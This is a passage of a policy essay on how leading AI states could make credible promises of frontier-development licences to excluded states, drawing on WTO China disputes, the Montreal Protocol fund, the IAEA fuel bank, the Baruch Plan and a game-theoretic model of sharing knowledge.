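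The United States changed less. Its Commerce Department reviewed China's economy in 2017 and concluded that it was still a non-market economy. Inside Trade's *China suspends non-market economy dispute with the EU at the WTO* summarises the American legal position that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's basic treaty on goods, already allows countries to be treated as non-market economies in dumping cases. If so, the United States never needed Section 15 for this power and did not lose it when the section expired. Vietnam, which joined the WTO in 2007, accepted a similar clause that expired at the end of 2018, but the Commerce Department kept Vietnam on its non-market list in 2024.

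### The case China stopped

China filed complaints against both the EU and the United States on 12 December 2016, one day after the deadline. Miles (2019) of Reuters reported that China pursued only the case against the EU, DS516. The dates come from antidumping.vn's *Dispute Settlement DS516* (2016), a copy of the WTO's case summary. The panel began late because the WTO's staff had too few lawyers available, and later postponed its report from the second half of 2018 to the spring of 2019.

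The parties to a WTO case see the interim report before anyone else. Politico obtained the interim report on China's complaint DS516, dated 27 March 2019, and reported in *China's Losing Fight at the WTO* (2019) that the ruling would have gone against China. On 7 May China asked the panel to suspend its work, as WTO rules allow a complainant to do. A panel's authority lapses if the suspension lasts more than 12 months. China never asked the panel to resume, and its authority lapsed on 15 June 2020.

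*China Pulls WTO Suit over Claim to Be a Market Economy* (Miles, 2019) quotes an anonymous trade official who said that China had lost so much that it did not want the world to see the reasoning. Nobody can check this account without a published report. It is plausible, though, because every other importer could have cited a published defeat, and leaving the case unfinished let China keep its interpretation. The lapse also left Vietnam and any later newcomer without an authoritative reading of the same words.

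The panel worked under some pressure. Robert Lighthizer, then the US Trade Representative, had told Congress that a bad decision on China's status would be "cataclysmic for the WTO", according to Alchempro's *PRC drops WTO dispute on market economy status against EU*. Outsiders cannot tell whether this influenced the three panel members. An applicant for a frontier licence would have the same doubt about any tribunal that a leading state had threatened.

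Winning might not have helped China much. The complaint attacked the EU's old method, which the EU replaced while the panel was working. WTO remedies generally apply only to future conduct, so the EU would not have had to refund duties it had already collected. The interim report came 27 months after the deadline. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips, quarterly sales of computing power would multiply about eightfold in that time, so a similar delay could remove most of the value of an excluded state's licence.

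The EU's new approach has been hard to challenge as a whole. Russia, whose entry terms had nothing like Section 15, challenged EU rules on adjusting producers' costs. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) reports that in July 2020 a WTO panel rejected Russia's challenges to the text of certain provisions, because it did not necessarily require officials to break WTO rules. A law that gives officials discretion is therefore safer for the importing country than one that requires them to discriminate. The panel did fault how the EU had adjusted Russian producers' costs, and the EU appealed.

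### The economy the importers expected

The importers had a serious argument that the date should not settle the matter. Many Western governments had expected China to become a market economy within the 15 years, and in their view it did not. State banks still direct credit, state companies dominate several heavy industries, and officials influence the price of land and energy. If cheap state loans and electricity lower a factory's home price, a duty calculated from that price will not protect a European competitor who pays market rates. In May 2016 the European Parliament voted by 546 to 28, with 77 abstentions, against recognising China as a market economy until it met the EU's own five criteria. EU trade officials still say that China's economic model causes "systemic distortions", according to Mint's *The stars are aligned in favour of strong India-EU ties*, and the EU's trade deficit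 with China reached €360 billion in 2025.

This is persuasive as economics but less convincing as a reading of the protocol. Section 15(d) already allowed China to end the restriction early by reforming, and the words "in any event" make sense only if the expiry date applied whether or not China had reformed. The importers could have asked in 1999 for an expiry that depended on reform. They can also still use benchmarks from outside China to measure Chinese subsidies, which were a large part of the complaint, because Section 15(b) has no end date.

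Leading AI states could say the same of an applicant that never became the careful regulator they had expected. If safety is a condition of the licence, the treaty has to include that condition and name who will judge whether it has been met. An unconditional date that the leaders privately regard as conditional is worse for both sides, because the applicant will plan around a promise that the leaders don't intend to keep as written.

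### An appeals court without judges

The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each case. WTO members appoint them by consensus, so one government can block every appointment. The United States did so from 2017, and by 11 December 2019 only one member was left. Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to appeal even though the Appellate Body cannot hear the case, which leaves the panel's ruling without legal force. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The director of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 such appeals, four in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

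Rich and poor members have both appealed rulings to a body that can no longer hear appeals. The United States did so in October 2020, a month after a panel ruled that its tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules. The EU did the same in the Russian case, as did Indonesia in 2022 after it lost a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore.

The United States complains that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers by creating rights and obligations members never agreed to. It repeated the complaint on 24 November 2026, when Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the body's vacancies. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records the exchange and notes that the United States had earlier listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some trade lawyers share parts of this criticism, and leading states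 may cite it when they negotiate the powers of an AI tribunal.

Even so, much of the system still operates. Between the paralysis and October 2026, members brought 55 new disputes, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Sixty-one members, including the EU, China and Brazil, have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration instead. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that this arrangement had resolved two appeals by March 2026, and that members had adopted five panel reports without any appeal in the previous two years. China could therefore challenge the EU's current method and get a final ruling, but it could not do the same with the United States, which has not joined the arrangement.

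### What other wording could have done

The protocol itself contains better drafting than Section 15(a).

| Provision | What it gave other members | End date in the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 15(a)(ii) | Freedom to ignore Chinese prices if producers could not prove market conditions | 15 years, for this subparagraph only | Disputed; similar duties continue |
| Section 15(b) | Outside benchmarks for measuring Chinese subsidies | None | Still in force |
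| Section 16 | Special limits on surges of Chinese imports | 12 years, for the whole section | Ended in December 2013 |
| Section 18 | Reviews of China's compliance | Yearly for eight years, then a final one in year 10 | Finished five years before the deadline in Section 15 |

Section 16 ends by providing that its application "shall be terminated 12 years after the date of accession". The United States used the section in 2009 to put tariffs on Chinese tyres, but both the United States and the EU let their laws under it lapse on time. The clear wording left nothing to argue about, but it isn't the whole explanation. The stakes were also lower, since importing countries could still use ordinary anti-dumping duties.

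A better Section 15(d) would have specified what importers had to do from 11 December 2016, such as using Chinese prices on the same terms as any other member's, and would have forbidden new measures with an equivalent effect. A frontier treaty could likewise state that an excluded state's developers may train on the same terms as everyone else's from a given date, and schedule a review two or three years before it. The WTO's reviews of China stopped in 2011, when a discussion of the approaching deadline would have been useful. Under Article IX of the WTO Agreement, members could have adopted a binding interpretation of the section, but this required a three-quarters majority, or 123 votes in 2016. The negotiators of 1999 may have left the wording vague on purpose, so that both governments could defend the deal at home.

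The tribunal's weakness also came from how its rules were drafted. A defendant can block a complainant's first request for a panel, as the EU did, causing a delay from 21 March to 3 April 2017, but it can't block the second request alone. If the parties can't agree on panel members, the WTO's Director-General appoints them, as happened in DS516. The rules provide no similar way to fill seats on the Appellate Body when members disagree. Members could have let the Director-General fill those seats, or made panel reports final whenever no appeal was possible. They discussed making panel reports final on 27 October 2026. The same day, Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) described the reform talks as having many ideas but poor prospects.

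The importers would have wanted to keep their protection whatever the wording. They had subsidy duties and, in the American case, tariffs under domestic law. A final ruling would at most have allowed China to retaliate. China buys enough from both for retaliation to hurt, but a small state would be in a much weaker position. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005, and arbitrators later allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. That was too little to trouble the United States, which kept the restrictions.

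## The ozone fund and the nuclear fuel bank: promises backed by money and stock

Antigua and Barbuda won its case against the United States but could not make it comply. A weak state is in a better position if whoever makes the promise hands something over in advance, and governments have tried this in at least two treaty systems. Industrial members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, pay into a fund that developing members help to run. Donors to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) paid for 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the raw material of reactor fuel, which the agency stores in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot get it elsewhere.

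### A ten-year delay

The most important of the chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Under *Article 5* of the treaty, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person each year could comply ten years later than other countries. Countries could qualify at any time until 1 January 1999. Once the parties had agreed which countries counted as developing, consumption per person determined which of them qualified.

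The delay was meant for "basic domestic needs", and 0.3 kilograms per person was also the most a country could use each year, so a country of 50 million people could use up to 15,000 tonnes. China and India, which had stayed out of the treaty, had about two billion people between them. Joining on these terms would have allowed them some 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world consumption in the mid-1980s. The industrial countries therefore had a strong reason to pay them to stop sooner and use less. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the fund.

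### Duties that depend on payment

The parties adopted the fund in London on 29 June 1990, along with a duty to transfer technology. The day before, UNEP's executive director had proposed that this duty require each party to take "every practicable step" to pass on the best substitutes quickly and on favourable terms (UNEP, *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology*, 1990). Under this wording, parties would only have to try, and private companies owned much of the technology.

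The London amendments also reversed the usual order of obligations by putting aid before compliance. Under Article 5(5) of the Montreal Protocol, developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations "will depend upon" the delivery of finance and technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, the non-nuclear states must meet their obligations whether or not the five nuclear-weapon states disarm.

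Article 5(6) and (7) turn this into a procedure. If Ghana cannot make a required cut because the money to convert its refrigerator factories has not arrived, it must first take all practicable steps on its own. It may then notify the treaty's secretariat in writing that it cannot comply because the promised help was inadequate. The secretariat immediately sends the notice to all parties, who must consider it at their next meeting, taking into account that Ghana's compliance depends on the finance. Until that meeting, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against Ghana, and the meeting can extend this protection.

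The parties decide such cases by the same rule they use for the fund. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose its answer. The procedure suspends enforcement but does not cancel the duty. If the donors blocked an extension, Ghana's protection from enforcement would end with the meeting.

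The condition gave developing countries leverage because, if the money didn't arrive, their factories could keep using CFCs, which would damage the ozone layer over the donors' own countries. An excluded state in an AI regime has no such leverage. If the leading states failed to deliver the computing power they had promised, suspending its duty not to train frontier models would not help, because it would lack the chips to train them. The condition would work better for such a state if the suspended duty were a service it already provided, such as policing chip smuggling.

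### What the donors paid for

The Executive Committee that runs the Multilateral Fund has seven seats for developing countries and seven for other countries. The two groups take turns chairing it. In 2025 its members included China, Cuba and Togo as well as Japan and the United States, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025).

The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, which soon looked too small. According to UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, the agency's new executive director, Elizabeth Dowdeswell, told governments that developing countries' consumption had risen by 54% and called for bold decisions on more help. The budget for the next three years was $510 million. Multilateral Fund figures show that the three-year budget then stayed between $450 million and $573 million until 2023, and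 rose to $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

By May 2025 the fund had received $5.06 billion, and the committee had approved $4.28 billion for 10,198 projects. About 61% of that went to Asia and the Pacific. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* gives a more recent total of $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries.

Applicants can work out roughly what they will get, because the committee publishes its funding limits. For hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the climate-warming gases that replaced many CFCs, it pays up to $13.76 for each kilogram a maker of household refrigerators stops using. A factory that used 20 tonnes a year could receive up to about $275,000. A country whose repair trade uses between 15 and 40 tonnes gets $145,000 towards its first 10% cut and must promise to make that cut without asking for more money. The committee pays for larger plans in instalments, and a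 government must report on how it used the last one when it requests the next, so each side risks only one instalment at a time.

By May 2025, projects had removed 498,605 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the harm each does to the ozone layer, compared with an expected 488,766. The total adds production to consumption, so a tonne that a Chinese factory both made and used could count twice. The fund's contribution is also hard to separate from other pressures, since substitutes became cheaper and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

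Still, developing countries as a group gave up CFCs by their 2010 deadline. The treaty had required a review of their situation by 1995. The review took place on time and left their ten-year delay in place, although industrial countries had by then moved their own CFC deadline forward to 1996.

The main blemish on the fund's record came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that air measurements showed emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, a rise that national reports had missed. Later studies traced much of it to eastern China, a region that had received money to stop production, and emissions then fell again. In July 2026 the fund's Executive Committee agreed to pilot projects for better atmospheric monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

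Equal representation did not prevent delay. When the parties agreed to cut HFCs in 2016, they asked the committee to write the funding rules within two years. It agreed on them in December 2024, six years late, and left some questions open. By then most developing countries were in the first year of their HFC limits. Donors also promise money for only three years at a time. Governments were due to negotiate the 2027–2029 budget in November 2026, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

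The fund has a more basic limit as a model for AI. It pays countries to abandon a harmful product that richer countries are abandoning too, and both groups eventually phased out CFCs completely. An excluded AI state would give up a valuable technology that the leading states would go on using and that, unlike CFCs, could provide a military advantage. Payments like the fund's, which cover the cost of new factory equipment, would therefore buy much less restraint in AI, and the leading states would have to offer something worth as much as the technology itself.

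The sums also differ. In 34 years, the ozone fund received less than 1% of the $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026.

### Iran's tenth of a French plant

The nuclear fuel bank deals with a different fear, that suppliers will stop selling to countries that rely on imported fuel. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5% uranium-235. Enrichment plants can also enrich uranium much further for weapons, so governments worried about proliferation would rather sell fuel than see more countries build these plants.

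Iran is the best-known example. In the 1970s the Shah's government put more than $1 billion into Eurodif, a French-led enrichment consortium, in return for a promised 10% of the output, according to MERIP's *The US and the Iranian Nuclear Impasse* (2006). The stake was indirect. *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a report that Iran held 40% of a company that held 25% of Eurodif, and adds that Iran never received any enriched uranium through this stake.

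Iran's new rulers halted the nuclear programme after the 1979 revolution. French companies claimed compensation for cancelled contracts, and Iran wanted France to repay the Shah's loan. In July 1991 the two governments were about to settle when the Iranian foreign minister also asked for enriched uranium, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. They settled at the end of that year. France repaid $1.6 billion but supplied no fuel, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

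A country that remembers Eurodif has good reason to doubt an ownership share in a plant on someone else's territory, though France could fairly answer that Iran withdrew first. In the mid-2000s, Russia proposed that Iran give up enrichment at home and join a venture on Russian soil, and the proposal met the same doubt. A state that bought a tenth of an American computing cluster would hold a similar asset, since Washington could stop it from using its share.

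### Ninety tonnes in Kazakhstan

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, pledged $50 million towards a fuel reserve owned by the IAEA. The investor Warren Buffett provided the money. The organisation made the pledge on the condition that, within two years, governments added $100 million and the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the plan. It later extended the deadline three times.

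Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان.. هل يصبح المحطة الختامية لليورانيوم الإيراني؟* lists the other donors as the United States ($49.5 million), the European Union (about $32 million), the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait ($10 million each), Norway ($5 million) and Kazakhstan ($400,000). Potential buyers gave little of the money, which covers the bank's estimated running costs until 2036.

France's Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom delivered the 90 tonnes of uranium in 60 steel cylinders in October and December 2019, thirteen years after the pledge. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, this was enough to fill the core of one typical 1,000-megawatt reactor or refuel it three times.

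A country can buy from the bank only if it meets the conditions published by the IAEA:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to one of its nuclear power plants.
- It cannot get the uranium from the market, another state or any other source.
- The IAEA's latest safeguards report found no diversion of its declared nuclear material.
- The Board is not considering any issue about its safeguards.
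- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that will cover the uranium supplied.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets the conditions and keeps the Board informed. No member state votes on the individual sale, so a single rival can't veto it as Greece vetoed North Macedonia. The Board still has indirect influence, because the fourth condition makes a country ineligible while its safeguards are on the Board's agenda. The Director General also has some discretion over what counts as "exceptional circumstances".

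The buyer pays the full cost of replacing what it takes. In 2010 the IAEA's *Agreement Signed to Set Up a Low Enriched Uranium Reserve* valued Russia's own 120-tonne reserve at about $250 million, which suggests roughly $60 million for one refuelling at that year's prices. The buyer may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the IAEA's agreement. The bank doesn't supply finished fuel, so the buyer must also find a factory to make it from the uranium.

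These rules would not have helped Iran in 1991, because it had no working power reactor to refuel.

The bank's location makes it less independent. The IAEA owns the uranium but keeps it in Kazakhstan, which has no ocean coast, and the agency made its transit agreements with Russia and China. The French shipment took more than four weeks by truck, ship and train. A country that had quarrelled with both Russia and China might qualify for the uranium and still have trouble getting it.

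### Why some countries did not trust it

The Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, compares this with the vote a year earlier on Russia's reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, when 23 countries voted in favour and eight against. The eight opponents had not really changed their minds. In the 2010 vote, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board.

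The distrust began with early proposals that would have required countries to give up enrichment to qualify for fuel. Many developing countries saw this as an attempt to take away a right they held under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The plan the Board adopted contains no such requirement and expressly preserves each country's right to build its own plants. *IAEA Fuel Bank* (Lewis, 2011) published the plan, which is dated a week before the vote. Suspicion continued partly because the sponsors had not hidden their purpose. Sam Nunn of the Nuclear Threat Initiative welcomed the bank as an alternative to national enrichment.

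The conditions had also become stricter during the negotiations. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) noted that an earlier draft required safeguards only on the supplied uranium, so nuclear-weapon states and countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have bought it. The final version excludes India, which voted for the bank anyway and said it would like to be a supplier.

No country has ever drawn on the bank, as its operator confirmed in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The IAEA designed it for rare use, so this does not mean it has failed. But nobody knows whether the Director General would release the uranium to a country that a powerful member wanted to punish. There is also no good evidence that the bank has persuaded any country to forgo enrichment. It removes one legitimate reason to build an enrichment plant, the fear of losing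 fuel supplies, but it would not dissuade a government that wants the option of a bomb or sees enrichment as a national achievement.

An AI reserve that guaranteed only the use of models would have the same weakness. Excluded states would be safe from a cut-off, but those that wanted to train their own models still wouldn't be allowed to.

### What a third party could hold for AI

The fuel bank comes close to escrow, in which a third party holds the promised good, although the buyer has to pay for the fuel. The ozone fund resembles escrow less, because donors replenish it every three years and help decide how to spend it.

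Money is the easiest thing to hold. In the invented licence example, a forfeit of 35 was enough to make the leading state deliver if it was certain to lose the money. Suppose it deposits *F*, which the holder is supposed to pay to the applicant if the leading state refuses a licence that is due. If the holder pays with probability *q*, the leading state delivers when its expected loss from refusing, 20 + *qF*, is more than its gain of 50. At a 60% chance of payment, the deposit has to be more than 50.

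The applicant gains as well, because a refusal no longer leaves it with nothing. It signs if *pV* + (1 − *p*)*qF* is greater than *C*. If the licence is worth 100 (*V*), the sacrifice is 40 (*C*) and the holder is sure to pay out a deposit of 35 (*F*), the applicant signs when it thinks its chance of getting the licence (*p*) is above about 8%, compared with 40% without a deposit. If the chance of payment (*q*) is 60%, the threshold is about 24%. The holder's independence therefore matters nearly as much as the size of the deposit.

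Real deposits would probably be too small. If a leading state thought that keeping out rivals was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, it would have to deposit a similar sum, and no legislature is likely to agree to that. A state that received the deposit also could not use it to buy chips from a company whose government has forbidden the sale.

AI goods are harder to store than nuclear fuel. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and the main upkeep at the Kazakh site is recertifying the cylinders. The table shows what an AI deposit would be worth if an excluded state had to wait five years.

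| Deposit | Condition after five years | Who could still prevent its use |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage | About a sixth of a new chip's performance | The exporting government |
| A fixed amount of computing time | The same number of calculations, but a smaller part of a frontier run | The government hosting the data centre |
| Access to a named model | Far behind newer models | The developer's government |
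| Money | Reduced by inflation and by the rising cost of frontier training | Governments that block the sale of chips |

The figure for chips uses CSIS's assumption that hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. The loss is much greater relative to the whole market. If sales of computing power kept growing at their recent pace, a deposit equal to 1% of one quarter's sales would equal about 0.01% of a quarter's sales five years later.

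The holder could avoid some of this by running the chips instead of storing them. Renting them to universities in excluded states would give those states some benefit during the wait, and the income could go towards replacements. But the stock would still shrink relative to the frontier unless the treaty set the deposit as a share of current production. The leading states would then have to add to it every year, and they could stop, so the deposit would again depend partly on a promise.

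Releasing the chips would raise the same difficulty as moving fuel out of Kazakhstan. Under American export controls, a holder in Switzerland might need a licence to hand them to Brazil, and Washington would have to grant that licence when it deposited the chips. If the chips had remote locks, as Scher and colleagues suggest for other purposes, the holder would also need the keys.

Computing time avoids some of these problems because nothing has to cross a border. By the figures in Scher and colleagues' draft, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 160,000 H100s a week at full speed. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, that is about $54 million. Real runs often reach less than half of full speed, so the cost is more likely to be over $100 million, close to what donors gave for the fuel bank. A group of mid-sized countries could afford this, but it would only pay for a run at the threshold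 Belfield describes. The leading run of 2028 may cost $6.6 billion.

Some software buyers have a supplier's source code kept with a third party, which releases it if the supplier goes out of business. An AI developer could protect access to a model in the same way by depositing the weights with a third party, which could run the model for foreign hospitals and ministries if a government ordered the developer to cut them off. The developer would have to deposit each new version, or the copy would soon be out of date. The third party should run the model and not hand over the weights, because nobody could recall them afterwards.

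Even so, the deposit would attract thieves. A small international office would need better security than the AI companies, which still rank low on the RAND scale that Belfield cites. This gives leading states a strong reason to refuse, at least for their most dangerous models.

The ozone fund holds money and the fuel bank holds nuclear fuel, but an applicant for a frontier licence wants a right to develop frontier AI. A government could deposit that right with another body as a signed licence, which would take effect when that body certified that the applicant had passed the agreed tests. Storing the licence would cost almost nothing, but the leading state's law would have to recognise it, and any limit set as a fixed number of FLOP would become less useful as the frontier advanced.

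An excluded state can also make a deposit. In May 2026 Kazakhstan told the IAEA that it was willing to take Iran's highly enriched uranium as part of a deal with Washington, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that Iran would want a custodian that would return the uranium if the United States broke its word. Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018. The fuel bank could not take the material under its existing legal arrangements, which cover only low-enriched uranium.

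An AI treaty could use the same arrangement for states that already own large clusters. These states would place their clusters under a neutral operator when they joined, and get them back if the leading states refused them a licence they were due. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, a state that withdraws loses its large clusters. A returnable deposit would not help a state that had no clusters.

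## When a leading state has reason to keep its word

A leading state will let others hold its deposit only if the whole bargain suits it. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer failed partly because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should go first.

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), presented to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, set out the American terms. An international Authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once that system was working and governments had agreed on punishments, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

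Five days later Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, proposed the reverse order. Governments would ban the bomb first and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. He was still arguing for this order two years later, when he told the Council that "before you control anything you must decide for what purpose" (UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting*, 1948).

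Under the order of steps the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to a survey of its uranium while the United States still had its bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington gave up little in the early stages and could have stopped partway and lost almost nothing. Under the order the Soviet Union proposed, the United States would have destroyed its bombs and then waited to see whether Moscow let inspectors in. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946), sent from Moscow, calls Gromyko's proposal disingenuous and says it obscured the basic issue of inspection.

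In December ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented its adoption. A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and knew that Truman would not either. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 Washington, too, was negotiating only for propaganda.

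A frontier licensing regime would follow the American order, with the excluded states going first.

### A bargain in small steps

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a bargain between rivals that needs no court or police to enforce it. They model two states trying to develop transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the relations between them, and one state starts ahead.

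In each period, both states decide whether to do research, which costs 1. Research may produce a discovery, which adds one unit to that state's knowledge, and may also cause an accident that harms both states equally. The state that is ahead then decides how much of its extra knowledge to share. Nobody knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take, but each new discovery at the frontier has the same fixed chance of being the breakthrough.

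A unit of knowledge yields a fixed income every period. If both states have it, they split the income, and if only the leader has it, the leader takes it all. Once either state reaches the breakthrough, it collects a prize and the other incurs a penalty in every later period, and neither has any further moves.

Without an agreement, the states race, although in some cases a laggard drops out once it falls too far behind. Under the agreement, the laggard does no research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery, the breakthrough, for itself. If either state breaks these terms, both go back to racing permanently.

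The leader benefits because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gains knowledge at no cost, and because the leader has already tested what it shares, the laggard does not repeat the leader's accidents.

### Gaps of one, two and three

In Stafford and Trager's main example, a payoff one period from now is worth 0.95 times the same payoff today. Research yields a discovery with probability 0.4, and a discovery at the frontier is the breakthrough with probability 0.1. Each state that does research adds expected accident losses of 0.25 per period for both states. A unit of knowledge earns 0.9 per period, the winner's prize is 1 per period and the loser's penalty is 4.

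An income of 1 per period, starting next period and continuing forever, is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 today. Sharing a unit halves the leader's income of 0.9, and the lost 0.45 per period is worth 8.55 today.

Under the bargain, the breakthrough arrives with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 in each period, so it takes 25 periods on average. An ordinary discovery is worth 8.55 to each state. The final one is worth 17.1 to the leader in income plus 19 for the prize, and costs the laggard 4 × 19 = 76. The leader's expected gain per period is

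−1 − 0.25 + 0.4 × (0.9 × 8.55 + 0.1 × 36.1) = 3.27,

and the laggard's is

−0.25 + 0.4 × (0.9 × 8.55 − 0.1 × 76) = −0.21.

Each state values a payoff in the next period at 0.95 of the same payoff now, and the bargain has a 0.96 probability of surviving to that period. Dividing each state's payoff for one period by 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.088 gives the value of the whole bargain, which is 37.2 for the leader and −2.4 for the laggard.

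A laggard that starts closer to the leader is more likely to overtake, so the value of racing depends on the gap. The values below are the model's solutions for gaps of one, two and three units. The leader's values apply just after a discovery, when the leader must choose whether to share.

| Gap | Laggard accepts | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader keeps its discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
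| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 35.3 | 32.2 | The laggard races |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 35.3 | 34.5 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 35.3 | 35.8 | The leader stops sharing |

Both states prefer the bargain only when the gap is two, and the leader prefers it by just 0.8. At that gap, the laggard expects to lose from the bargain but accepts it because racing would be worse. At a gap of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. At a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its knowledge to itself.

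A leader has more reason to share when losing the race would be worse for it. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's penalty from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at every gap, because it no longer fears losing enough. The risk of accidents also gives it a reason to share. With the penalty at 4, if the expected harm from accidents exceeds 0.45, the leader prefers to share however far behind the laggard is, because it wants to stop the laggard's experiments. That may be the most hopeful case for a state with few chips, provided it would do dangerous research if left out.

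### Why paying the laggard can fail

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take it and then race. With regular payments, the leader has less reason to keep paying each year. It keeps making discoveries and the laggard doesn't, so the gap grows and the leader has less to fear from a race.

Suppose a laggard would give up the race once it was five units behind. The leader could then stop paying without consequence. At a gap of four, the laggard can see that the payments are about to end, so it starts racing while it still has some chance. The leader foresees this and stops paying at four, which gives the laggard a reason to race at three. If both states reason this way, they never make the deal.

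Sharing knowledge keeps the gap between leader and laggard constant. In year ten the laggard can still resume the race no further behind than it was in year one, so the leader has as much reason to share as it had at the start.

Stafford and Trager find cases where both kinds of deal work and cases where only payments do. Payments fail when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is still far off, because the laggard can then predict when the money will stop.

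The paper also mentions letting the laggard use the leader's technology through an online connection, without learning how it works. It does not model this option separately, but the option resembles a payment. A Kenyan hospital system that runs on an American model benefits every day, but Kenya comes no closer to building its own model, and its government's threat to build one weakens as the frontier advances. On this reasoning, excluded states should ask for knowledge and training while they wait, as well as the use of models.

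The bargain can hold even when one side cannot see everything the other does. This is true, for some parameter values, in one extension of the model where the laggard can do research in secret, and in another where the laggard cannot tell when the leader has made a discovery. In the second case, the leader shares one unit at fixed intervals whether or not it has found anything new. Stafford and Trager suggest a practical version in which the leader hands over all its research up to a certain date. A treaty could move that date forward every few months, which an outsider could check more easily than a promise to share in proportion to progress.

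### What the model leaves out

The model has two players, but a licensing regime would have two leading states and well over a hundred excluded ones. If Indonesia stopped its research, the United States would still have to worry about China, so Indonesia's restraint is worth less to the United States than a sole rival's would be. Knowledge shared with Indonesia could also leak to China. The bargain fits the United States and China better than it fits either of them and an outsider, although China may be close enough behind to prefer racing.

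Knowledge in the model comes in equal units that both sides can count. In practice, a leading laboratory could hand over a hundred research papers and leave out the two that matter. The model also gives the laggard the same chance as the leader of making a discovery in any period, which overstates the chances of a state with a tiny share of the world's chips.

The biggest difficulty in applying the model here is that its laggard never gets to build the breakthrough, whereas an excluded state is promised the right to become a frontier developer. The model therefore explains how a leader could be held to its interim deliveries, but not why it would grant the licence.

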